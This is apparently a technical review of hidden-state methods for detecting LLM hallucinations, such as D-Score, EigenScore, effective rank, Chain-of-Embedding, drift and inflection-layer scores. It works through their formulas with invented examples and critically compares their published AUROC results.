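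### Counting directions

A small volume can have two different causes: short vectors, or vectors that lie close to a few shared directions. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, separate the two by counting how many singular values are within a factor *τ* of the largest:

$$D_\tau=\#\left\{i:\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i}\le\tau\right\}$$

If the singular values are 100, 40, 12 and 3 and *τ* is 10, the cut-off is 10 and the score is 3, because three of the values exceed the cut-off. Doubling every vector doubles every singular value but does not change the score.

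They also treat a high score as a sign of hallucination. They argue that a false claim can conflict with something the model has learned, so the hidden states represent both the claim and traces of the evidence against it. They prove that if these traces lie at right angles to the rest of the representation and *q* of their singular values exceed the cut-off, the score rises by at least *q*. But the proof assumes that the conflict exists and takes this convenient form.

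D-Score had a higher AUROC than the Hidden Score in every comparison Raimondi and colleagues made. On FAVA-Annotation, its AUROC was 0.63 with Llama-2-7B, 0.67 with Llama-3-8B and 0.64 with Vicuna-7B. On RAGTruth summaries, it was 0.57, 0.62 and 0.60, respectively. These figures are from the best layer for each model, so a user who had to choose the layer in advance might get lower ones.

They also tested the explanation that the score detects conflicts with the model's knowledge. If it does, it should work better on errors that the model can recognise. They asked each model whether each passage contained a hallucination and dropped the hallucinated passages that it failed to flag. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.64 to 0.65 for Vicuna-7B, but it stayed at 0.63 for Llama-2-7B. Only Llama-3-8B showed a clear improvement, and its reduced set had just 118 passages.

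A few extreme vectors could distort the score. In the example above, raising only the largest singular value from 100 to 1,000 would raise the cut-off to 100 and reduce the score from 3 to 1. An attention sink at the first token could have this effect, because the method uses every token in the text and does not centre the vectors. Raimondi and colleagues also warn that long or complex passages can raise the score even when they are not false.

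### Wide clouds with little volume

Results for dispersion link wrong answers to tokens that are too similar, while results for the Hidden Score and D-Score link them to tokens that are too different. Part of the conflict may come from the formulas, because one set of vectors can have more dispersion than another but less volume. In two dimensions, where volume is area, the vectors (12, 1) and (2, 1) are 10 apart, so their dispersion is 5, but they span an area of only 10 because they point in nearly the same direction. The vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) are closer together, with a dispersion of 3.5, but span an area of 25.

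Both findings could therefore hold for the same answers if the correct ones formed long, thin clouds and the incorrect ones formed smaller, rounder clouds. This is only a possibility, because the two groups tested different material and measured it differently. Ding and colleagues mostly used questions with a single checkable answer, measured only the answer and averaged over all layers. Sriramanan and colleagues used annotated passages, included the prompt and took one layer at a time. A direct test would calculate both scores on the same answers.

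The two explanations are harder to reconcile than the formulas. Semantic collapse implies that a hallucinating model represents too little, while conflict with stored knowledge implies that it represents too much. Each could occur in a different kind of error, since a false claim can't conflict with knowledge the model doesn't have. But if the score must be low for one kind of error and high for the other, using it to detect errors would first require a way to distinguish the two kinds.

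### Token geometry and next-token loss

Better evidence links the shape of the cloud to how well a model predicts a text. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) measured the cloud's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points vary. It is 1 for points along a curved wire and 2 for points on a crumpled sheet, even in a space with thousands of dimensions.

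The main method estimates the intrinsic dimension *d* of the token representations from the distances between neighbouring tokens. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within a given radius grows with the *d*-th power of the radius. A token's fourth-nearest neighbour should therefore be about $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as its second-nearest. That is twice as far on a line, 1.41 times as far on a plane and 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions. The method finds the value of *d* that best fits the measured ratios across all the tokens.

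They applied this to 2,244 texts, each cut to 1,024 tokens, in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. They compared the result with each text's average surprisal, which is the same as its next-token loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In all four models, texts that the model predicted badly had a higher intrinsic dimension, and this correlation appeared from the early layers onwards. Two other ways of estimating the dimension gave similar results. Shuffling the tokens of a text, which makes it much harder to predict, also raised the dimension.

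Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link through the last layer. The step from the final hidden states to one raw number per vocabulary token mostly preserves the shape of the cloud. In Llama, the logarithms of the dimensions before and after this step had a correlation of 0.98. The researchers also show that in a simplified case, the average entropy of the output probabilities grows with the logarithm of the dimension, and in Llama the two had a correlation of 0.6. So a cloud that varies in more directions tends to go with less certain predictions, which tend to have a higher loss.

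This fits the Hidden Score and D-Score, which also associate more varied tokens with unreliable output, better than it fits semantic collapse. But next-token loss doesn't measure truth, since a correct sentence can have a high loss because it contains an unusual name, and a common misconception can have a low loss. The estimates also need about 500 tokens to be reliable, so they don't work for most short answers.

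The effect of shuffling also depends on which vectors a researcher compares. Viswanathan and colleagues note that in earlier work, shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension instead of raising it. The earlier researchers compared only the last tokens of many texts, so they measured differences between texts, not within one.

### Comparing several answers to one question

Researchers can also compare whole answers within one layer. They ask a model the same question several times, take one vector from that layer to represent each answer, and measure how similar the vectors are.

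Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sampled *K* = 10 answers to each question and took the hidden state of the last token of each answer at the middle layer. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix *Z*, they calculate

$$\Sigma=Z^\top J Z,\qquad \text{EigenScore}=\frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The matrix *J* subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries. This generally leaves in place the direction that hidden states share, unlike the centring described earlier, which subtracts a mean vector. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma+\alpha I$ and play the same role as the squared singular values in the Hidden Score. The constant *α* = 0.001 keeps the logarithm finite when two answers have identical vectors.

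Suppose a model gives two answers whose vectors, after this subtraction, both have a squared length of 25. If the vectors are identical, the eigenvalues are 50.001 and 0.001, and the EigenScore is −1.50. If they are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 25.001 and the score is 3.22. A low score means the answers agree. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of reliability because a model that has learned the answer should give it consistently.

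With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.80 on CoQA and 0.82 on SQuAD, two sets of questions about a supplied passage. A simpler method that compares the wording of the ten answers reached 0.75 on both. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where the model has to answer from memory, EigenScore reached 0.77 and 0.83, and the simpler method reached 0.74 and 0.83. Hidden states helped most on CoQA and SQuAD, which have longer answers. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, they gave no clear advantage, and the ordinary probability of the answer did slightly better than either method.

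The method worked better with the last token than with an average over all the answer's tokens, and better with layers near the middle than with the first or last ones. Accuracy improved as the number of answers rose to about 15, then levelled off. It dropped when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, went above 1. Chen and colleagues also limited extreme values in the hidden states so that the model would repeat the same wrong answer less often. This raised the AUROC by about 0.01 in LLaMA-7B. The method did less well in a later test by Sriramanan and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.59 on FAVA-Annotation.

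### Effective rank

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, replaced the determinant with a measure that is easier to interpret. They put the answers' vectors into a matrix, calculate its singular values and divide each one by their sum, so that the results add up to 1. They then take the entropy of these shares and raise *e* to that power:

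$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten identical vectors have an effective rank of 1, and ten vectors of equal length at right angles to one another have an effective rank of 10. If five answers share one vector and five share another at right angles to it, the effective rank is 2. A nine-to-one split gives 1.75. Wang, Wei and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the effective number of different meanings among the answers. The formula also works with vectors from several layers of each answer, but their main experiments used only the middle layer.

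The effective rank of real hidden states is not a literal count of distinct meanings. Ten vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.9 between every pair have an effective rank of 5.8, even if all ten answers mean the same thing. It can still order questions by how much their answers vary, and the AUROC depends only on that order.

Across four sets of questions, effective rank had an average AUROC of 0.764 for Llama-2-7B, 0.755 for Llama-2-13B and 0.777 for Mistral-7B. EigenScore averaged 0.762, 0.752 and 0.771. Effective rank was the best of six methods in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but it led EigenScore by an average of only 0.002 to 0.006. It did about as well as semantic entropy, which uses a second model to group the sampled answers by meaning. The main advantage of effective rank is that it does not need the second model.

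### Tokens of one answer and answers to one question

High similarity is a good sign under EigenScore and effective rank but a bad sign under dispersion. These interpretations are compatible because the vectors being compared play different roles. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the tokens "capital", "Australia" and "Canberra" contribute different things to the sentence, so a good answer might well need different hidden states for them. The last tokens of ten answers to the same question all end a response to that question, so there is little reason for their hidden states to differ if the model knows the answer.

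Similarity between the tokens within an answer can vary independently of similarity between answers. If a model writes exactly the same sentence ten times, the ten last tokens have the same hidden state, because the model computes them from the same text. This is true however widely the hidden states of the tokens are spread within the sentence. If the model instead names Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne in three otherwise identical sentences, the answers differ more, but the spread within each sentence might hardly change.

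This resolves the apparent conflict between dispersion and EigenScore, but not the one between dispersion and the Hidden Score or D-Score, because all three of those measures compare the tokens of a single text. EigenScore and the Hidden Score use almost the same formula, a log-determinant, but EigenScore applies it to answers and the Hidden Score to tokens.

Dispersion gives each answer its own score, so a user can compare two answers to the same question. EigenScore and effective rank give one score for the whole set of sampled answers, as Sriramanan and colleagues point out about EigenScore. If nine answers are "Canberra" and one is "Sydney", all ten share the same score. Sampling is also much slower. In their timing test with Llama-2-7B, the Hidden Score took an average of 2.7 seconds per passage for all 32 layers, while EigenScore took 98 seconds, including the time to generate the extra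 answers.

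## How far representations move from layer to layer

Scores that compare layers measure how much an answer's representation changes as it passes through the model. Wang et al. and Ding et al. expect a reliable answer's representation to change a lot, because they think the model keeps refining it at each layer. Other researchers take the opposite view and look for representations that stabilize early.

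Wang and colleagues borrowed the idea from psychology, where quick intuition is more prone to error than slow deliberation. They guessed that hidden representations would also take a more direct route through the layers when the answer was wrong. The analogy is loose, because a transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so a longer route means larger updates but no extra computation.

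### Chain-of-Embedding

Their method, Chain-of-Embedding (CoE), averages the hidden states of an answer's tokens at each layer. This gives the same centre $c_\ell$ that dispersion uses. The method also includes layer 0, which holds the vectors that the model looks up for the tokens before any processing. The centres $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_L$ form a path, and each step along it has a length and an angle:

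$$M_\ell=\lVert c_{\ell+1}-c_\ell\rVert,\qquad A_\ell=\arccos\big(\cos(c_\ell,c_{\ell+1})\big)$$

The first of their two scores, CoE-R, combines these as ordinary real numbers:

$$\text{CoE-R}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M_\ell}{M_{\text{total}}}-\frac{A_\ell}{A_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here $M_{\text{total}}$ is the straight-line distance from $c_0$ to $c_L$, and $A_{\text{total}}$ is the angle between them. The ratios $M_\ell/M_{\text{total}}$ add up to the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance, so a path twice as long as the straight line gives 2. The angles work the same way. CoE-R is therefore high when an answer's path is much longer than $M_{\text{total}}$ but its angles add up to only slightly more than $A_{\text{total}}$.

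In an invented example, two answers pass through a model with three layers. They start and finish at the same points.

| | Answer A | Distance | Angle | Answer B | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | (1, 0) | | | (1, 0) | | |
| Layer 1 | (4, 0) | 3 | 0° | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 90° |
| Layer 2 | (4, 4) | 4 | 45° | (1, 1) | 1 | 45° |
| Layer 3 | (0, 4) | 4 | 45° | (0, 4) | 3.16 | 45° |

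The straight-line distance between the first and last points is 4.12, and the angle between them is 90°. Answer A's path is 11 units long, or 2.67 times the straight-line distance, and turns through 90°, the smallest possible total. Its CoE-R is (2.67 − 1)/3 = 0.56. Answer B's path is only 1.35 times the straight-line distance but turns through 180°, twice the minimum, so its CoE-R is (1.35 − 2)/3 = −0.22. The score predicts that A is more likely to be right.

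The second score, CoE-C, treats each step as a complex number, which works like an arrow of length $m_\ell=M_\ell/M_{\text{total}}$ pointing at the angle $A_\ell$. The score is the length of the average arrow:

$$\text{CoE-C}=\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\Big(\sum_{\ell}m_\ell\cos A_\ell\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{\ell}m_\ell\sin A_\ell\Big)^2}$$

Answer A scores 0.84 and answer B scores 0.43, so both formulas rank the two answers in the same order.

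Wang and colleagues give two versions of CoE-C. The pseudocode divides each distance by $M_{\text{total}}$, as above, but the formula in the main text does not. Without the division, A scores 3.45 and B scores 1.75. Doubling the length of all of B's vectors would raise its score to 3.51, ahead of A, without changing the shape of its path. The version with the division is therefore the better one to use when reproducing the method.

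### How well Chain-of-Embedding works

The signs in the formulas match the pattern in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, where the representations of correct answers moved farther between layers but changed direction less. The larger distances fit the idea that the model keeps reworking its answer, but the smaller changes in direction do not.

Wang and colleagues then tested both scores on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the scores with ten existing methods that need no labelled answers. Some of these methods use only the output probabilities, while others sample several answers. The table gives the average AUROC across the seven models.

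| Type of question | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K, MATH) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning (CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The better of the two CoE scores beat all ten existing methods in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and question type. This comparison favours CoE because the better score was chosen after seeing the results, but each score on its own also had a clear lead on average. The scores are still far from reliable. On mathematics, where CoE-C did best, a cut-off that kept 95% of the right answers would also have kept 73% of the wrong ones.

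Chain-of-Embedding (CoE) transferred better than two trained detectors. With Llama3-8B, a detector called ITI reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, compared with 0.75 for CoE-C. ITI had been trained on that dataset. On three sets of mathematics and science problems, ITI and a second detector, which was trained on Wikipedia errors, scored between 0.44 and 0.51, while the CoE scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.75. A detector trained on mathematics might have done better, so the comparison mostly shows how poorly these two performed on unfamiliar questions.

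### Why one score reversed and the other did not

CoE-R had a low AUROC of 0.38 on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, and it also scored low when Ding and colleagues tested it with the same model on GSM8K. It reached only 0.43, while CoE-C reached 0.71.

Wang and colleagues also tested distance and angle separately. With Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, distance alone had an AUROC of 0.75, so the angles must have caused the reversal. This model's representations therefore tended to turn more for right answers than for wrong ones. The rule that they turn less for right answers did not hold even across two generations of the same model family.

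They attribute CoE-C's better performance to its resistance to extreme values, and prove that one unusually long step can raise CoE-C by no more than it raises CoE-R. But long steps were not the problem here, since distance worked well without the angles.

A simpler explanation is that CoE-C makes little use of the angles. If an answer's representations turned 30° more at every layer, all the arrows would rotate together, so their average would keep the same length and the score would not change. The angles affect the score only through how much they differ from one another. Consistent with this explanation, the AUROC of CoE-C was within 0.03 of that of distance alone in all twelve tests on Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2-7B.

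For most purposes, then, CoE-C measures relative distance. This makes it safer than CoE-R when nobody has checked whether angles relate to correctness in the expected direction in a new model. When they do, angles can help. With Llama3-8B on reading comprehension, angle alone reached 0.64, compared with 0.57 for distance alone and 0.65 for CoE-R.

### Drift of the most attended tokens

Averaging representations over all tokens can hide movement between layers. If one token's representation moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2) and another's moves from (1, 0) to (1, −2), their average stays at (1, 0). Averaging over all tokens also gives each one the same weight, so Ding and colleagues average only the tokens that receive the most attention.

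Each layer has *H* attention heads, which work in parallel. When a head processes a token, it gives a weight to that token and to each earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. The importance of token *j* is the average weight that it receives from the answer's final token *T*:

$$s_{\ell,j}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}a^{(\ell,k)}_{T,j}$$

Here $a^{(\ell,k)}_{T,j}$ is the weight from token *T* to token *j* in head *k* of layer *ℓ*. The method keeps a fixed share of the tokens with the highest importance, which form the set $K_\ell$. It averages their hidden states and then averages the distances between adjacent layers:

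$$\bar h_\ell=\frac{1}{|K_\ell|}\sum_{t\in K_\ell}h_t^{(\ell)},\qquad \text{Drift}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\lVert\bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell\rVert$$

Adding the distances instead of averaging them would rank the answers identically, because every answer from one model has the same number of layers.

The pseudocode instead defines a token's importance as the average attention it receives from all the tokens in the answer. This favours early tokens because more tokens come after them. Suppose an answer has four tokens and each one spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The first definition gives all four an importance of 0.25, while the second gives 0.52 to the first token and 0.06 to the last. The two versions could select quite different tokens, so a published AUROC may not apply to both.

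The method selects tokens afresh at every layer, so some of the measured drift may also come from shifts in attention. If it picks a token at (1, 0) in one layer and a different token at (0, 1) in the next, it records a drift of 1.41 even if neither token has moved. Keeping the same tokens throughout would remove this effect.

On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, drift was lower for wrong answers and had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for dispersion. In a separate test on four models, drift's AUROC was 0.72 with Llama2-7B, 0.60 with Qwen1.5-7B, 0.79 with Llama3.1-8B and 0.95 with the DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B. It was higher than dispersion's on all but the DeepSeek-distilled model.

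Using only some of the tokens seems to help. Ding and colleagues varied the share of tokens they kept from 10% to 100% on TheoremQA with Qwen1.5-7B. Selecting tokens by attention worked better than selecting them at random, and keeping 40% or 50% worked best. They ran this test on only one model and one dataset, so the best share may differ elsewhere.

### Combining dispersion and drift

D2HScore rescales dispersion and drift to run from 0 to 1 and gives each a weight of one half:

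$$\text{D2HScore}=0.5\cdot\text{dispersion}_{[0,1]}+0.5\cdot\text{drift}_{[0,1]}$$

Rescaling usually sets the lowest value in a set of answers to 0 and the highest to 1. If dispersion runs from 1 to 9 across the set and drift runs from 20 to 60, an answer with a dispersion of 5 and a drift of 30 has rescaled values of 0.5 and 0.25, and its D2HScore is 0.375. A user therefore needs a reference set before scoring a single answer, and one extreme answer can compress the scores of all the others.

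Ding and colleagues tested the combination on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five benchmarks: GSM8K, TheoremQA, MMLU, Belebele and MGSM (a translated version of GSM8K). Because they graded by exact match, many of the "hallucinations" are ordinary mistakes in reasoning. In one, the model calculated a $20,000 profit on a renovated house, but the reference answer was $70,000. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of D2HScore, then that of the best of seven existing methods, including both CoE scores.

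| Model | GSM8K | TheoremQA | MMLU | Belebele | MGSM French | MGSM Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| Llama3.1-8B | – | – | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.81 / 0.78 | – | – |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.61 / 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.67 |
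| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.52 | – | – | – | – |

D2HScore had the highest AUROC in 18 of the 20 cells. The two exceptions were on MMLU, where CoE-R beat it with Llama2-7B (0.624 to 0.602) and energy, a score computed from the model's raw outputs before softmax, narrowly beat it with Llama3.1-8B. Five of the 18 wins were by less than 0.01, and D2HScore's median lead across all 20 cells was about 0.035.

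The highest figure, 0.985, was on Belebele with the DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B, where even output entropy detected wrong answers well (0.933). One possible reason is that the model writes long chains of reasoning and Ding and colleagues capped every answer at 1,024 tokens. An answer cut off before its conclusion would count as wrong and might be easy to recognise. CoE-R still reached only 0.62 here, although the other methods easily separated right answers from wrong ones.

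Some of the smaller leads may also depend on few errors. The FPR95 values for Llama3.1-8B on Belebele are all multiples of 1/71, which suggests that the model got only 71 of the 900 questions wrong. A lead of 0.03 could easily shrink or grow with a different set of 71 errors. The MGSM results are uncertain too, because the benchmark has only 250 problems in each language.

In the test on four models, combining the two parts into D2HScore improved AUROC slightly, by 0.006 to 0.024 over the better part alone. With Qwen1.5-7B, however, the combination had a worse FPR95 than dispersion alone (91% compared with 86%), so a user who wanted to keep nearly all of that model's right answers would have done better with dispersion.

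### Movement or longer vectors

Drift is an unscaled distance, so a high value could mean that the model is reworking the answer, or only that the answer's vectors are long.

The published Chain-of-Embedding results point towards vector length. Turning less shortens the distance between two vectors of given lengths, so the extra distance that right answers covered in Qwen2-7B probably comes from the lengths. Dividing by $M_{\text{total}}$ does not remove a difference in length confined to the middle layers. It also means that a smaller gap between the first and last layers could account for part of the result.

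Longer vectors could explain both of the original findings. A step from (4, 0) to (4, 4) has a length of 4 and turns the vector by 45°. A step from (8, 0) to (8, 6) has a length of 6 but turns the vector by only 37°. Wang and colleagues report that the middle layers of wrong answers lay closer to the origin, and they use this to explain the larger angles. However, they read this from a two-dimensional projection, and the usual method of making one subtracts the mean first, so the plot's origin may not be the true zero.

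Dispersion raises the same question. For any set of token vectors with centre *c*,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\lVert h_t\rVert^2=\lVert c\rVert^2+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\lVert h_t-c\rVert^2$$

The average squared length of a set of vectors equals the squared length of their centre plus their average squared distance from it. If right answers have both a centre farther from zero, as the CoE experiment suggests, and a wider spread, as Ding and colleagues found, their token vectors must be longer on average. If all token vectors in a layer had the same length, a wider spread would mean a centre closer to zero, and the two findings could not both hold for the same answers. The published figures come from different models, so nobody can use them to settle whether the vectors are longer, but a researcher could compare the lengths directly.

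Even if length predicts correctness, that would not support the claim that the model refines its right answers more thoroughly. Experiments that change hidden states suggest that their direction matters much more to the answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes a test in which researchers copied hidden states from one run of Llama 3.1 8B into another to see whether the model would then solve a GSM8K problem. They took about 65,000 copies that had worked and rotated each one away from its original direction without changing its length:

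$$\tilde h=\lVert h\rVert\left(\alpha\,\hat h+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\hat u\right)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the original direction, $\hat u$ is a random direction perpendicular to it, and *α* is the cosine between the old and new vectors. The success rate fell steadily as *α* decreased. With a completely random direction, only 20.7% of the copies still led to the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where changing the direction of a late hidden state affected accuracy far more than changing its length.

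Right and wrong continuations also differed in direction in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026). The researchers added either a correct or an incorrect token to a text, and the hidden state moved about equally far in both cases but in different directions. This doesn't contradict the drift results, because the researchers chose the tokens instead of letting the model write the answer, but it shows that a model can represent right and wrong answers differently without its hidden state moving farther for one of them.

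Computing two more AUROCs on the same answers would help separate movement from length, one for the average vector length alone and one for drift after rescaling every $\bar h_\ell$ to length 1. If length alone did as well as drift and the rescaled drift fell to about 0.5, the original score would have been measuring length. If the rescaled drift stayed near 0.76 on GSM8K, changes in direction would be the better explanation. Rescaling can reverse the order of two answers. In the invented example, it lowers the ratio of path length to shortest distance from 2.67 to 1.08 for answer A and raises it from 1.35 to 2.08 for answer B.

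The number of tokens needs a similar control, because the average of more token vectors tends to have a smaller norm when the vectors point in different directions. Raimondi and colleagues recommend reporting their own score separately for texts of different lengths, and the same check would suit drift.

Even a real change in direction may have nothing to do with the answer. For every attention and feed-forward update, *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) records the update's length and, separately, how much it raises or lowers the raw score (logit) of the token the model writes. Suppose this score depends only on the first entry of a vector and rises with it. An update of (0, 10) would then add a lot to drift without changing the score, while an update of (2, 0) would add less drift but raise the score. If right answers had more drift but no greater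 increase in this score, it would be hard to argue that the extra drift came from the model working out its answer.

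## How early a representation settles into its final form

Drift adds up all the movement between layers, wherever it happens. Two tokens can have the same drift even if one reaches its final form halfway through the model and the other only in the last few layers. Bu and colleagues think this timing reveals uncertainty, with hidden states settling early for confident, correct tokens and continuing to change for uncertain ones. However, another group found that in long mathematical reasoning, correct answers contained more tokens that settled late.

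### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

$$p^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, which gives one raw score (logit) per vocabulary token. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer *ℓ*. The predicted words are often sensible because the residual connection tends to keep hidden states at different depths in the same coordinate system.

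Suppose a model could choose only between "Canberra" and "Sydney". If their raw scores were 1 and 2 at layer 20, the provisional probability of "Canberra" would be 27%. If the scores were 3 and 1 at the last layer, that probability would be 88%. The model would have switched from the wrong city to the right one between those two layers.

Bu and colleagues give the example "Puerto Rico was added to the United States". The logit lens gave "Rico" in the earliest layers, since little else is likely to follow "Puerto". At the position of "was", it gave "became" in the middle layers and "was" only near the final layer. Both words are correct here, so a late change can reflect a choice between acceptable wordings.

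*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. Even where the lens seems to work, a middle layer may represent the same feature differently from the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small translation step for each layer while leaving the model unchanged. Without such a correction, a prediction that seems to settle late may have been present earlier in a form the output matrix could not decode.

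### The inflection layer and its two scores

Bu and colleagues first compared the provisional probabilities at each layer with the final ones. The curves for individual tokens were too erratic to use, and a tuned lens would have added computation. They therefore compared the hidden states directly, using the cosine between each layer's state and the last one:

$$s_t^{(\ell)}=\cos\big(h_t^{(\ell)},h_t^{(L)}\big)$$

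One between-layer measure compares each layer's hidden state with the final one, so the similarity always ends at 1. It takes little compute, but the similarity can stay high even when the prediction changes. Suppose a hidden state has three entries, where the last two are the raw scores of two tokens and the first affects neither score. A middle state of (10, 1, 2) and a final state of (10, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, yet the first token's probability rises from 27% to 73%.

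The next step is to find the layer where the curve of similarities bends most sharply. Bu and colleagues smooth the curve and calculate its curvature from its slope $s'$ and the change in its slope $s''$:

$$\kappa^{(\ell)}=\frac{|s''|}{\big(1+(s')^2\big)^{3/2}}$$

The inflection layer *τ* is the layer with the highest curvature from layer 10 onward. Earlier layers fluctuate too much to include. *τ* divides the curve into an exploratory part and a final part, each with its own score.

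The stability score is 1 minus the variance of the similarities up to the inflection layer. The convergence score is the average rise per layer after it:

$$\text{Stability}=1-\mathrm{Var}\big(s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(\tau)}\big),\qquad \text{Convergence}=\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{\ell=\tau+1}^{L}\big(s^{(\ell)}-s^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

A token's score is the average of the two, and a high value is supposed to mean confidence. To score a whole answer, Bu and colleagues add up the token scores, weighting each by the attention it receives from the answer's final token. They take these weights from the last-layer attention head that spreads its attention most evenly over a reference dataset.

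### Results on question answering

They tested the method on six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four question sets: CoQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and NewsQA, which asks about news articles. They sampled 1,000 questions from each set and judged answers mainly by how much their wording overlapped with the reference answer. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.62 for the 1B Llama on SQuAD to 0.84 for the 8B Llama on Natural Questions.

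The method had a higher AUROC than all six existing methods in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.005 to 0.066 and averaged 0.03. It also led on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.71 for both Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, and on translation, with 0.83 and 0.86. Bu and colleagues also report PRR, but they expand the abbreviation in three different ways, so AUROC is safer to rely on.

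The method needs only one answer per question, which helped cut the computing time for Qwen-7B on CoQA and NewsQA from about 25 hours to about one. Sampling-based methods often need five answers per question, but that alone would not make them 25 times slower. Bu and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to other processing in the comparison script, so a more efficient script might narrow the gap.

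### A convergence score that favours late settling

The formula for convergence is simpler than it looks. Each similarity in the sum appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and last, so everything in between cancels. The similarity at the last layer is always 1, which leaves

$$\text{Convergence}=\frac{1-s^{(\tau)}}{L-\tau}$$

The score therefore depends only on the position of the inflection layer and the similarity there. It contains no information about whether the later layers moved smoothly towards the final state or wandered on the way, although Bu and colleagues introduce it as a measure of decisive convergence. (This holds exactly for the published formula, which uses the similarities before smoothing.)

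For a given inflection layer, the score is higher when the hidden state is less similar to its final form. With 12 layers left, a similarity of 0.2 gives a score of 0.067, and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.017. A later inflection layer also raises the score. At a similarity of 0.7, the score is 0.015 with 20 layers left and 0.075 with four left.

An invented example shows how this can reverse the original idea. Two tokens pass through a 32-layer model. Token A's similarity stays at 0.2 until layer 20, then rises linearly to 1. Token B's rises steadily from 0.2 at layer 1 to 0.8 at layer 16, then slowly to 1.

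| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection layer | 20 | 16 |
| Similarity at that layer | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Convergence | 0.067 | 0.013 |
| Token score | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Token B comes close to its final form much earlier, but token A scores higher on both formulas. The formulas give higher scores to a curve that stays flat and then rises steeply. That shape may well be a useful signal, but it doesn't match the claim that confident tokens emerge in early layers.

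### Two weak parts and a strong sum

Bu and colleagues also tested each score alone and compared their attention weights with uniform averaging. The table gives the AUROCs for the largest model in each family.

| Model and dataset | Full method | Stability alone | Convergence alone | Full method with uniform averaging | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, CoQA | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
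| Qwen-7B, NewsQA | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-7B, SQuAD | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-7B, Natural Questions | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Llama-8B, CoQA | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Llama-8B, NewsQA | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Llama-8B, SQuAD | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Llama-8B, Natural Questions | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

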